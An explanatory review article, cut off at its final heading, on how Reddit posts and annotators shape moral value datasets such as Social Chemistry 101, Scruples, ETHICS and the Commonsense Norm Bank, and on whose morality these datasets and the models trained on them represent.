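# Whose morality internet-derived value datasets represent

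## How web posts become moral training data

A value dataset pairs situations with human moral judgements, and researchers use it to train or test AI systems. A typical entry describes someone talking loudly in a crowded cinema and labels it "morally wrong". Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn to predict text from very large amounts of it and that now run chatbots. Developers want the models to recognise what people find cruel or rude, and examples of such behaviour are easier to find than rules.

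Three datasets from 2020, Social Chemistry 101, Scruples and ETHICS, set the pattern for most of what followed. They required tens of thousands of everyday moral problems, many of which came from the internet, especially the discussion site Reddit. Some of the moral judgements came with the posts, from other users, and the rest came from annotators, people paid to write or label the judgements in a dataset. Social Chemistry 101 and Scruples present their work as descriptive ethics, the study of what people judge right and wrong, rather than normative ethics, the study of what is right. The judgements they describe always belong to particular people, and which people depends on a series of small decisions made in turning forum posts into a finished model.

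### One post, from forum to model

Someone planning a wedding wants to disinvite a friend who has been disparaging the marriage, and asks r/AmItheAsshole (AITA) whether that would be wrong. AITA is a Reddit community where people describe a personal conflict and others judge who was in the wrong. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) uses this post as one of its examples, so the path from post to training data is unusually easy to trace.

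The poster first chooses which quarrel to describe and from whose side. The other person in the quarrel doesn't get to give their account. Moderators, the users who run the community, require every title to open with a tag: "AITA" for something the poster did, "WIBTA" ("would I be...") for something they are considering, or "META" for talk about the forum itself.

Commenters reply with verdicts on the poster's conduct, written as short codes. YTA means the poster is at fault, NTA that the other party is, ESH that everyone is, and NAH that nobody is. INFO is a request for more detail. Other readers vote the comments up or down.

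Social Chemistry 101 does not use the AITA commenters' verdicts. Forbes and colleagues took post titles from an existing scrape (a bulk copy made by a program), removed the opening "AITA for", put the rest into the present tense and dropped administrative posts. They also left out the body of each post, so annotators saw only a single line, such as one about wanting to uninvite a possible ex-friend. The dataset therefore contains the annotators' moral judgments about situations posted on AITA.

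The answers take the form of rules of thumb, one-line norms such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". An annotator reads the situation and writes between one and five of them. Forbes and colleagues asked for rules that would explain good and bad behaviour to a five-year-old. Each rule had to contain an action and a judgement of it, and had to make sense to a reader who had never seen the situation. It also had to be neither too vague nor too specific. For a situation about not tipping a cashier last Tuesday, "It's rude to be cheap" fails as too vague, while "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores" passes. (The approved rule makes sense only in a place where tipping a cashier is a live question. The team limited its scope to English-speaking cultures in North America.)

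The wedding line produced at least three rules: whoever pays for a celebration may invite whom they like, it is reasonable to withdraw an invitation when the friendship is over, and it is tacky to tell people they can't come after inviting them. The dataset keeps them all even though they conflict, because Forbes and colleagues see moral dilemmas as conflicts between norms.

An annotator, usually a different one, then breaks each rule down along 12 dimensions, including how legal the action is, how much cultural pressure surrounds it, and which broad moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity) the rule touches. To rate how good or bad the action is, this annotator records what the rule's writer meant, not a personal opinion, on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Disagreement can show up only in a separate field, which asks what portion of people would probably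 agree, in bands from almost no one to over 90%. Each answer is one person's guess about public opinion, not a poll result. Most rules have only one such guess, since 292,000 rules received 365,000 breakdowns and the repeats went to a subset.

Researchers decide who does this work. Candidates took a paid qualification with a quiz on the guidelines, then wrote a few rules that the team checked by hand before admitting them to the main pool. The 137 people who took part wrote an average of more than 2,000 rules each.

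In the last step, Forbes and colleagues trained language models, including GPT-2, to learn *p*(*r*, *b* | *s*), the probability of a rule *r* and its ratings *b* given a situation *s*. They joined the three into one sequence of text *x* and used the standard objective, which maximises the product of *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁ ... *xᵢ*₋₁) over all positions *i*. This trains the model to predict each piece of the sequence from the pieces before it. They also varied which parts were given and which the model had to generate, so that the same model could write a rule that fits a description ("a rule about loyalty that most people would accept") or rate an existing one.

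The generated rules were fairly relevant, but results on other measures were uneven. Human raters scored how well the rules fit situations outside the training data, on a scale from 1 to 3. The largest GPT-2 averaged 2.53 when it generated its own ratings, compared with 1.25 for rules drawn at random. When it had to match a requested level of public agreement, it scored only 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rules take the form "It is rude to..." and don't identify who found the behavior rude.

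In total, 104,000 situations went through this process. About 32,000 came from r/confessions, a Reddit community for personal admissions, and 30,000 from AITA, so Reddit supplied about 60% of the situations. Another 30,000 were mostly tame sentences from ROCStories, an existing collection of short everyday stories written by crowdworkers. The last 12,000 were headlines from the American advice column Dear Abby.

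### When the forum's verdict is the label

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi had supplied the AITA titles, and their own paper, *Scruples* (2020), did use the verdicts. It collected 32,766 AITA posts from November 2018 to April 2019, with 626,714 judgements from commenters. A program filtered out deleted posts, very short ones and anything by a moderator. In a hand-checked sample, 56% of posts needed to be discarded. The program then counted each direct reply to a post that contained a verdict code as one vote.

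Here the commenters are the judges, and the median post has only eight judgements. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues reprint a post by a smoker who walked down a flight of stairs to avoid a homeless man in a wheelchair who was asking for cigarettes. Of eleven commenters, four blamed the smoker and seven did not. Because the code NTA translates to "the other party is wrong", the post's recorded label is that the homeless man was in the wrong.

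Lourie and colleagues keep the 4–7 split alongside the label and ask models to predict it. They argue that many situations are inherently divisive, and that a model should be able to distinguish a situation where half of people would object from one where it is uncertain whether people would object. For a second part of Scruples, they pair 10,000 actions from the post titles and have at least five paid annotators pick the less ethical action in each pair.

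ETHICS, by contrast, was meant to include only clear-cut cases and leave out those that people disagree about. The dataset, introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), has more than 130,000 examples in five parts, on justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday moral intuition. Annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain produced most of them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The other examples are about 11,000 long cases, each one to six paragraphs, which come from AITA with the forum's judgement attached.

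Hendrycks and colleagues kept an AITA post only if it had at least 100 votes in total and at least 95% of them were for the same verdict. To count the votes, they added the upvotes on each comment with a clear verdict to the tally for "wrong" or "not wrong", then set any negative tally to zero. They also removed highly sexual or political posts.

The two methods can label the same thread differently. Suppose an NTA comment gets 1,900 upvotes and a YTA comment gets 100. Under the ETHICS rule, the post has 2,000 votes and 95% agreement, so it is included as a clear case of "not wrong". Scruples would count this as a tie because each comment is one vote. Its labels therefore reflect the views of people who wrote comments, while ETHICS labels mainly reflect those of the much larger group who upvoted them.

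The 95% filter removes cases on which AITA's voters disagree among themselves, but not cases on which they agree with each other and differ from people who never visit the forum, because those people cast no votes. In one relevant check, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten English-speaking annotators from India relabel each short example in the everyday-intuition test set, and the majority answer matched the original label 93.9% of the time. They suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. The result is fairly reassuring for one-sentence cases about plainly bad behaviour, but the check did not include the AITA cases.

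Hendrycks and colleagues also kept about 1,000 AITA posts on which the vote was close to even, between 40% and 60%, to see whether models could tell contested cases from clear ones. A post with a 70–30 split went into neither the contested set nor the clear one. The three models they tested in 2020 mostly couldn't tell the difference, scoring 56%, 58% and 69% on a measure where 50% is chance.

### Pooling the sets

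Later projects combined these collections. Moral Stories (2021) took rules of thumb from Social Chemistry 101 and had annotators write short narratives around them. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and the University of Washington built the largest collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, to train Delphi, a model that answers moral questions with phrases like "it's rude". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues report in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) that the public sent their online demonstration of Delphi more than four million queries.

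Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, count 1.7 million judgements in Norm Bank. About 1.5 million of those, nearly nine-tenths, trace back to the 137 annotators of Social Chemistry 101. Moral Stories adds 144,000, Social Bias Frames, a dataset about prejudiced statements, 28,000, and ETHICS 21,000. The team presumably got from 292,000 rules to 1.5 million judgements by using templates to turn each annotation into questions and answers, and the larger figure does not count separate acts of judging.

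| Dataset | Source of the situations | Who judges | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | r/confessions, AITA, ROCStories, Dear Abby | Annotators | 104,000 situations, 292,000 rules of thumb |
| Scruples (anecdotes) | AITA | AITA commenters | 32,766 posts, 626,714 verdicts |
| Scruples (dilemmas) | Pairs of actions from AITA titles | Annotators | 10,000 pairs |
| ETHICS | Annotators, plus AITA for the long cases | Annotators, plus AITA voters for the long cases | Over 130,000 examples |
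| Moral Stories | Annotators, starting from Social Chemistry 101 rules | Annotators | 144,000 judgements in Norm Bank |
| Commonsense Norm Bank | Four earlier datasets | As in the originals | 1.7 million judgements |

### Training, testing and everything else on the web

Researchers can train a model on the judgements in a value dataset, as they did with Delphi, or use the dataset to test a model. In a test, they show the model situations and count how often its answers match the labels. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that ETHICS serves to "measure, but not load, ethical knowledge", and thought it too small to teach a model ethics from scratch.

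Researchers usually call a model's rate of agreement with annotators "accuracy", which treats the annotators' moral judgments as correct and marks a model wrong when it disagrees. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* and prefer the word "agreement". They are especially critical of ETHICS, which presents several of its parts as tests of philosophical theories, although paid workers with no training in philosophy wrote the examples. For the part on well-being, the workers ranked experiences by how pleasant a typical American would find them.

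The third way morality gets into a model is through general training, which uses no value dataset. Every large language model first learns from general text, most of it from the web, and that text is full of people praising, blaming and apologising. Two results suggest that models learn much of their morality this way. Forbes and colleagues trained one copy of their largest GPT-2 on Social Chemistry 101 alone, without the usual general training beforehand. Its rules scored 1.37 for relevance, compared with 1.25 for random rules and 2.53 for the normal version. Delphi, which starts from a model with extensive general training, reached 86.9% agreement with Norm Bank's labels after seeing only 0.1% of the training examples, and about 93% after seeing all of them. A small sample of judgements seems to be enough to draw out what a model has already learned from general text, though some of the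 0.1% result must also reflect learning the expected answer format.

In tests by Jiang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3 matched Norm Bank's labels 60.2% of the time without examples, and GPT-4 matched them 79.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that general training is not enough and that models need explicit moral teaching. But GPT-4 matched most of the labels even though they had not trained it on Norm Bank, and the score rose steeply from one generation to the next. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its remaining gap cannot be used to judge current models.

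### Which sets are in use in 2026

Clausen and colleagues found 45 datasets for assessing the moral judgement of language models and trace "the vast majority" back to ETHICS, Scruples and Social Chemistry 101. That is a bit strong, since their own table classes 18 of the 45 as independent. But the other 27 borrow heavily from one another, and even sets from 2025, such as Value Portrait and DFAR, descend from the 2020 originals. Clausen and colleagues also count 18 datasets that contain Reddit data. They don't include Moral Stories, which starts from rules that annotators wrote partly in response to Reddit titles, so Reddit's influence extends somewhat beyond those 18.

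ETHICS has spread most widely because it became part of general-purpose tests for language models, including the multiple-choice test MMLU. OpenAI later had people translate MMLU into other languages, and another project, Global-MMLU, reused most of those translations.

English still dominates. Of the studies in the survey, 60 cover English, 12 Chinese, and six each Hindi and Spanish. These counts overstate the coverage of other languages, since the two translated versions of MMLU share material but are counted separately. Translated items also keep their original frame. In the French and German versions, the question is still what is clearly wrong by ordinary American moral standards in 2020. Translation also changed the meaning of some items. In French, the narrator turns up the radio to match the neighbour's noise, and in German the narrator does it so that the neighbour can't sleep. A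 few teams have written material for a particular language from the start. CMoralEval and Flames were written for Chinese, and EMoTES-3K adds Tagalog scenarios that its makers wrote with bilingual Filipino students.

The survey does not cover the related Moral Foundations corpora, one drawn from Twitter and one from Reddit. Annotators of these corpora tag posts with the kind of moral concern the writer expresses. The tags record how people talk about right and wrong, not who was at fault. The categories come from the same theory as the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a psychological test of how much a person weighs concerns such as care, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers now give that questionnaire to language models and compare the answers with those of human groups.

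The other instrument they commonly borrow is the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of nationally representative samples in dozens of countries. Unlike those who build datasets from Reddit or Mechanical Turk, its organisers choose the population they want to describe and then sample from it. Clausen and colleagues conclude that the datasets they reviewed rest mostly on Western theories and Western data, often North American. Psychologists use the term WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) for the societies that also dominate their own research.

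Researchers have begun using survey answers to test language models. WorldValuesBench (2024) turns World Values Survey responses into questions for them. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, describes a newer group of benchmarks that check whether a model reproduces the spread of moral opinion in a human population, rather than whether it gives a single right answer, as older tests did.

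## Four answers to the question of whose morality it is

Researchers have given four main answers: the judgements belong to the narrow public that writes on the web, to nearly everyone, to the people who build the datasets and models, or to no population at all. All four are claims about statistical representation. A sample represents a population when its answers have the same distribution as the population's. For example, a dataset in which 60% of judges condemn an act represents a country on that act if about 60% of the country would condemn it too.

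Much of the literature behind these answers is about language models and their general training text, and only some is about value datasets. The arguments mostly apply to the datasets too, because many of their situations came from the same web, but the "no population" answer changes a good deal when applied to them. The papers argue in ordinary prose, so the numbered steps are reconstructions.

### A narrow public

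*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a critique of ever-larger language models, argues that even a very large collection of web text doesn't contain everybody's views, because people drop out at four points. Some never get online, so web text over-represents the young and people in developed countries. Others get online and then leave. The paper cites research on Twitter that documents people who received death threats and then had their own accounts suspended, while the senders kept theirs.

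Those who leave may write somewhere else, but the programs that collect web pages are less likely to find them there. Few links point to older people's blogs about age discrimination, for example. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were under 30.

Filtering removes more people's writing. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a program to pick out web pages that resembled the Reddit-linked text, Wikipedia and books. Another training set, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, excludes every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words are about sex, so the rule also removes pages from sites that gay and transgender people built for themselves.

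Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, add language and country to the answer. They put the English share of OpenAI's training text at 93%, a figure from the GPT-3 period, and note that only about half the world was online. They also object to treating the values of WEIRD societies as human values in general.

The argument then runs:

1. The people who write on the web, and keep writing there, are younger, richer and more often English-speaking than humanity as a whole.
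2. Collecting and filtering web pages favours the sites those people use.
3. Their moral views differ from other people's.
4. More text from the same places does not bring in the people who are missing.
5. So moral data from the web, however large, record the judgements of a narrow public, and models that learn from them reproduce those judgements.

Step 4 is just arithmetic. Suppose a group makes up a share *p* of the population and a share *q* of the dataset. A fraction *a* of the group condemns some act, and a fraction *b* of everyone else does. The population's rate of condemnation is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, the dataset's is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*, and the gap between them is

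(*q* − *p*)(*a* − *b*).

The formula does not include the number of posts. Suppose people under 30 are half of a population but 80% of a forum, and 70% of them condemn an act, compared with 50% of people 30 and over. The forum will show 66% condemning the act where the population would show 60%, whether the forum has a thousand posts or a billion. The gap also depends heavily on step 3, because if *a* and *b* are equal, the gap is zero no matter who is missing.

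The two papers describe slightly different publics. Benkler and colleagues worry that Western values will crowd out those of other countries and of older people. Bender and colleagues worry about dominant views within a country, and expect English text from the United States and Britain to over-represent white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist opinions. A young, educated, Western public would not obviously hold all of these opinions. Evidence that models' values are closer to those of Americans than to those of Nigerians would support Benkler and colleagues' claim but do little to support or weaken Bender and colleagues' claim.

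If the narrow-public answer is right, a model should resemble a population less the further that population is from the rich, English-speaking web. Training a larger model on the same kind of text should not improve the resemblance, but adding text from the missing groups should. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, summarize the idea as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) still uses the make-up of the training text to explain how early models framed moral questions.

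### A shared core

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted only clear-cut cases in ETHICS, which gave them a reason to think that where their annotators came from mattered less than it might seem. They avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Examples are judged under normal circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have to do it. Other workers then relabelled the examples, and the team discarded those with low agreement.

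Jiang and colleagues defend collecting judgements in bulk by presenting Delphi as a large-scale version of the "decision procedure for ethics" that the American philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951. Rawls suggested looking for the common patterns underlying many people's judgements of many moral cases. Jiang and colleagues cite research in experimental philosophy, which tests philosophers' thought experiments on ordinary people, for the claim that such intuitions are "surprisingly stable across demographic groups". They also argue that learning from many people's examples leaves less room for the researchers' own values than writing rules would.

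Put together:

1. Value datasets consist mostly of everyday situations, such as lying to a friend or keeping extra change.
2. On situations like these, people of nearly every background agree.
3. Builders avoid the topics that divide people and remove the cases on which their judges split.
4. So the remaining labels would come out much the same whoever did the judging.

In the formula, *a* − *b* is close to zero, so the error stays small however large *q* − *p* is. If 99% of the young and 98% of the old condemn an act, the forum from the earlier example is off by 0.3 percentage points. A yes-or-no label can stay the same even when the error is larger, since 66% and 60% are both labeled "wrong".

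The argument depends mostly on step 2, and step 3 can't support it, because the filters reflect only the answers of the people who were asked. The research that Jiang and colleagues cite helps somewhat, but it concerns philosophical intuitions, and a person's view of a thought experiment may be more widely shared than their view of who pays for a wedding. Step 3 is also truer of ETHICS than of Norm Bank, the largest collection. Most of Norm Bank comes from Social Chemistry 101, whose creators deliberately kept conflicting rules.

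Neither team fully holds this answer. Hendrycks and colleagues report that their Indian annotators did not reproduce 6% of the labels. They take this as a sign of some disagreement between cultures, and write that the dataset would be better with value systems from more communities. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a predictor of what participants in the United States think, and most of its annotators as white and educated. They add that a crowd can share a prejudice, which is why Rawls later wanted principles of justice and common judgements to correct each other.

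On this view, new annotators in Lagos or Hanoi should reproduce nearly all the existing labels. Where they don't, the cause should usually be language or missing context, and real moral disagreement should occur mostly in the kinds of cases the builders left out.

### The builders

The web contains Catholic forums, Maoist essays and libertarian blogs, and somebody has to decide how much of each goes into a model and which of them the model will sound like. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) list the decisions that can carry an ideology, by which they mean beliefs about how society should be ordered. These include the model's architecture, the selection of training text, and post-training, when developers use examples, ratings or written principles to teach the model how to answer. One common post-training method is reinforcement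 learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes it towards the kind they rate highly. Developers can also add standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Any of these can shift a model's views, whether or not anyone intends it.

Buyl and colleagues doubt that there is a neutral position for developers to aim for. If they are right, a developer who removes one slant adopts another. They draw on Michel Foucault and Antonio Gramsci, for whom the idea of ideological neutrality is badly formed, and on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who prefers open competition between rival views to a pretence of neutrality.

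The steps are:

1. The web contains many incompatible moralities.
2. Turning it into a dataset or a model requires choices about what to keep, who labels it and which answers to reward.
3. No neutral way of making those choices exists.
4. Developers in different places, with different beliefs, customers and governments, choose differently.
5. So the morality that comes through is the one the builders selected, knowingly or not.

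Buyl and colleagues report that a model's stance varies with its maker's region as well as with the language of the question, and infer that the supply of text in each language can't be the whole explanation. Their title is stronger than that inference. They did not try to identify causes, because most developers publish too little about how they build their models. A company's region is also only a rough proxy for its creators' ideology. A firm may be following the law or serving its home market, in which case its staff chose the model's morality but may not hold it themselves.

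Builders' choices are easier to see in the value datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues decided which topics were too divisive to ask about, and Forbes and colleagues decided what a proper rule of thumb looks like. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a critique of Delphi, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) point out that the first Delphi paper highlighted answers that three of its own authors had judged "approximately correct", including a warning against drinking coffee while pregnant. Jiang and colleagues accept that they could not avoid some value-laden choices and claim only to have minimized them.

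If builders are the main influence, rival companies that train on much the same web text should end up with noticeably different models. Their base models, which have learned only to predict text, should differ less, and the differences should grow during post-training. A developer should also be able to change a model's morality even if the internet stays the same.

### No population

Boelaert and colleagues, in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025), reject the other three answers' assumption that a model shares the views of some group, large or small. An earlier version of the paper contrasts their view with two existing ones: "representativity", the idea that models can stand in for human respondents, and "social bias", the idea that models favour some social groups over others. Their own term is "machine bias": on any one question, a model's answers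 vary far less than a human population's, and the group closest to those answers changes at random from one question to the next. They think critics who distrust models as substitutes for survey respondents are right, "but probably not for the right reasons".

The argument is:

1. A model shares a group's morality only if it resembles that group consistently, from topic to topic and under trivial changes of wording.
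2. On each question a model gives nearly the same answer every time.
3. Which group that answer resembles changes from question to question, with no social pattern.
4. So a model's answers express no population's morality, and a resemblance on one set of questions is an accident of the set.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) identifies three assumptions behind the claim that a model matches a culture, and step 1 depends on them. Stability means the match survives changes in how the researcher asks. Extrapolability means a match on a few issues predicts a match on others. Steerability means a prompt can reliably make the model take a named culture's point of view. The first two matter most here, because a model could fail on steerability and still have a settled outlook of its own.

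Forced choices can also produce a coincidental resemblance between a model and a group. A model that answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin will match an evenly split group perfectly and a group that is 90% in favour badly, without having learned anything about either. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that this explains many reports that models represent one group better than another.

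Boelaert and colleagues describe answers with too little variety, while Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe answers that are spread too evenly. Either pattern would prevent a model's answers from matching a human group's, but the same model can't show both on the same question under the same test. The two teams may be describing different models or different ways of asking.

None of this applies directly to a value dataset, because a particular person wrote each label and it doesn't change when someone reorders the options. For datasets, the case for "no population" rests on pooling. Suppose three annotators judge the same three acts. Each thinks two are wrong and one is fine, but each excuses a different act. By majority vote all three acts are wrong, a stricter verdict than any of the annotators would give. The same can happen with groups. Talat and colleagues go further and argue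 that an average of judgements can't substitute for an ethics, because people arrive at their norms through argument and dissent, which averaging leaves out.

Pooling might also affect models directly. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) describes models that portray different countries similarly, placing them all near the middle of the scale.

If this answer is right, changing the topics should change which population appears closest, and changing the order of the options might too. No group should consistently be closest over enough topics, so a steady lean towards the same few countries across many unrelated questions would be strong evidence against this answer.

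### Which answers can be true together

Most pairs are compatible, at least in a weakened form.

| Pair | How both could be true | Where they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow public and shared core | People agree on everyday cases, and the skew matters only on contested ones | How many cases are really uncontested |
| Narrow public and builders | The web supplies a skewed mix, and developers add to the skew or correct part of it | Which of the two has more effect |
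| Narrow public and no population | A narrow public wrote the data, but models' answers do not follow that public | Whether models lean consistently towards WEIRD groups |
| Shared core and builders | Everyone agrees on the core, and builders settle the rest | Whether builders elsewhere would choose the same core |
| Shared core and no population | Models are steady on agreed cases and erratic on disputed ones | Whether the erratic answers extend to everyday cases |
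| Builders and no population | Developers' choices add up to a mixture that nobody holds, including the developers | Whether a model's slant is consistent across topics |

Researchers most often treat "narrow public" and "no population" as rival answers. Qi and colleagues present them as alternatives, and *Synthetic social data* (2025) describes the findings of Boelaert and colleagues as contradicting the "social bias hypothesis". The contradiction is real for models' answers, since a lean can't be both systematic and random, but it doesn't apply to the question of who wrote the training text.

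The narrow public and the builders are hard to separate for a different reason: some facts support both answers. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 narrowed the range of people in the data, but it was also a developer's decision. Benkler and colleagues attribute the dominant values in AI to the culture that produces most of the training data "and models", which covers both explanations. Qi and colleagues favour the training data as a cause but allow that human feedback may also contribute.

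### The questions that divide them

Six questions separate the answers, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Who is in the data? Surveys of forum users and annotators can settle this. A broad mix would take away the starting point of the narrow-public answer, while a narrow mix would leave the shared core untouched.
2. How much do peoples differ? This is the *a* − *b* of the formula, and it needs the same moral cases put to people in many countries. An average over all topics won't do, because the shared-core answer is only about everyday ones.
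3. Whom do models resemble? The candidates are educated Westerners, all groups about equally, the society of each model's maker, or nobody in particular.
4. How stable is the resemblance? If it disappears when a researcher rewords the questions or changes the topic, then whatever the third question turned up was partly a product of the test.
5. What causes it? Comparing a base model with its finished version separates the effect of the web text from that of post-training, although developers chose the web text too.
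6. Can anyone change it? If missing voices are the cause, the remedy is new text from new people. If post-training is the cause, different ratings or written principles should be enough. And if models have no settled outlook, asking one to answer as a Nigerian would may well change its answers without bringing them any closer to what Nigerians think.

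## Who posts, judges and labels

Men are now only a little over half of American Reddit users, and most users are 30 or older. The 2016 survey that Bender and colleagues cited, in which two-thirds of users were male and most were under 30, is out of date. American users are still richer and much better educated than other Americans. But Reddit's overall demographics don't establish whose judgements end up in a value dataset, because AITA draws a different crowd from the rest of Reddit, and nearly nine-tenths of the judgements in Norm Bank derive from the work of 137 annotators, whose views may differ from the forum's.

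### Reddit's users

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,511 US adults in the first half of 2026 which social media they ever use. A quarter of adults said they use Reddit. The sample represents all US adults, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points overall and a larger margin for smaller groups.

| | Share of each group that uses Reddit, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Age | 18–29: 40%; 30–49: 35%; 50–64: 18%; 65 and over: 6% |
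| Sex | Men: 27%; women: 23% |
| Education | High school or less: 12%; some college: 27%; college graduates: 36% |
| Income | Under $30,000: 16%; $30,000–$69,999: 20%; $70,000–$99,999: 27%; $100,000 or more: 36% |
| Party | Republican or leaning Republican: 20%; Democratic or leaning Democratic: 32% |
| Place | Urban: 27%; suburban: 29%; rural: 16% |
| Race and ethnicity | White: 25%; Hispanic: 19%; Black: 26%; Asian: 43% |

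Gottfried and Park (2025) found much the same a year earlier in *Americans' Social Media Use 2025*. In their survey, 26% of adults used Reddit. The share was 15% among those with a high school education or less and about 40% among college graduates.

These percentages show how common Reddit use is within each group, so working out the make-up of Reddit's users also requires the size of each group. About a fifth of American adults are under 30, and 40% of them use Reddit, so under-30s who use the site are about 8% of all adults. Since 25% of all adults use it, people under 30 are a bit under a third of its users. The same calculation gives about 53% for men and roughly half for college graduates, who are only somewhat more than a third of all adults.

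Reddit's users are therefore skewed more by education than by sex. In the formula for a sample's error, (*q* − *p*)(*a* − *b*), *q* − *p* is the graduates' share of users minus their share of adults, which is about 0.14. If 70% of graduates and 50% of everyone else condemn some act, *a* − *b* is 0.20, and Reddit's users would condemn the act 2.8 percentage points more often than the country would. Age, party and place would each add some error, but the groups overlap (many of the young Democrats are also urban graduates), so adding up the separate errors would count part of the error twice.

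The survey counts anyone who ever uses Reddit, including people who once read a thread they found through a search. Particular groups of users can differ quite a bit from the whole. Among Americans who regularly get news on Reddit, 67% are men, 39% are under 30 and 63% are Democrats or lean that way, according to Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025). So the old picture of Reddit still fits its news readers fairly well on sex, though not on age.

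Pew's surveys don't cover Reddit's many users outside the United States. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the site had 130.3 million daily users worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. About 80% of its revenue came from the United States, but the American share of users is smaller, since an American visitor usually earns the company more than a foreign one. *Reddit im Fokus* (2026), a German market report, reports that the number of American users is falling. If that number is falling while the total stays flat, the foreign share must be growing.

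People who are offline can't contribute to any web data. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology, estimated that about 2.2 billion people, roughly a quarter of humanity, were offline in 2025. That is well below the half that Benkler and colleagues assumed in 2023, but most of the people who have come online since then presumably don't judge strangers' personal disputes in English.

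### AITA's posters and commenters

Many people who post on AITA give their sex and age in shorthand, such as "F29" for a 29-year-old woman. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy in the r/AmITheAsshole*, used this shorthand to find out who posts there. They started with 456,200 posts from a public archive covering 2014 to 2022 and extracted sex and age from each post with both a pattern-matching program and a language model. They kept a post only if the two results agreed.

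The double check was necessary because both methods made mistakes. The program labelled "I'm 24" as "male, 24", and the language model sometimes assigned a gender by guesswork, such as labelling a poster who mentioned "my husband" as a man. The pattern-matching method came from *Social Norms on Reddit* (De Candia and colleagues, 2022), an early demographic study of the forum. Any earlier count that kept the "I'm 24" mistake would have misclassified some women as men.

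Hou and colleagues also dropped users who contradicted themselves across posts, which left 105,376 people. Of these, 72,921 (69%) were women. The median birth year was 1998, and half were born between 1994 and 2002. The typical poster was therefore a woman who was 24 or younger when she posted.

How far this holds for all posters depends on who discloses their gender with a tag such as "F29". Women outnumber men among the disclosers by 2.25 to 1. If women were twice as likely as men to disclose, they would make up only 53% of posters, and at 2.25 times as likely they would make up exactly half. A difference that large seems unlikely, but the data don't rule it out. The data also don't show whether people tell the truth about themselves, and the method classifies posters only as men or women.

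The bigger gap is in data on the judges. Hou and colleagues know the sex and age of about 2% of the people who comment on AITA. People disclose these details when they tell a story of their own, so someone who only comments never gets into the database. Of the 2,441,511 users in the archive, 1,720,007 only comment. About 218,000 both post and comment, and 40,030 of those disclosed their age and sex.

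They found that disclosers were about as active as other users who both post and comment, with averages of 29 and 26 comments respectively. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether disclosers resemble the 1.7 million others in age, sex or anything else.

Even less is known about voters, whose upvotes decide the labels on the long cases in ETHICS, because Reddit does not publish who voted for what. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by AITA's moderators of 2.8 million visitors a week in 2026. That weekly figure is larger than the number of accounts that posted or commented in all the years of the archive. Most visitors do not post or comment, though some of them vote.

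The skew is stronger among commenters than among posters, at least in the comments that Hou and colleagues could trace to an adult of known age and sex. Women wrote 81% of these 126,716 comments, which came from 18,111 people on 36,163 posts. The median age was 26, and only a tenth of the comments came from people older than 38. Although 18% of Americans aged 50 to 64 use Reddit, evidently few of them comment on these posts.

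A few regulars also do a lot of the judging. Hou and colleagues left out anyone with more than 100 comments because they wanted to study ordinary users, and very active ones dominate the forum. Scruples mentions no such limit, so someone who comments on 500 threads gets 500 votes in the dataset, one per thread.

The AITA posts also cover a narrow range of subjects. Almost half of the 36,163 are about family and 28% are about romance. Only 5% concern work or school, and 4% concern strangers or society at large.

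The quarrels on AITA may be the ones that people have anyway. Yudkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Investigation of Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, analysed 369,161 AITA posts and found that the most common dilemmas involved obligations to people one is close to, while dishonesty drew the most condemnation. They then surveyed 510 Americans, in a sample stratified to match the census, and concluded that their findings extend beyond Reddit.

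Those findings are mainly about the kinds of dilemma people face and with whom. The follow-up therefore supports using AITA as a source of *situations*, at least for the United States, but gives much less support to AITA's verdicts. Two groups can have the same quarrels with their relatives and still disagree about who is at fault, and 510 people could have re-judged only a small fraction of the 369,161 posts.

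### The annotators

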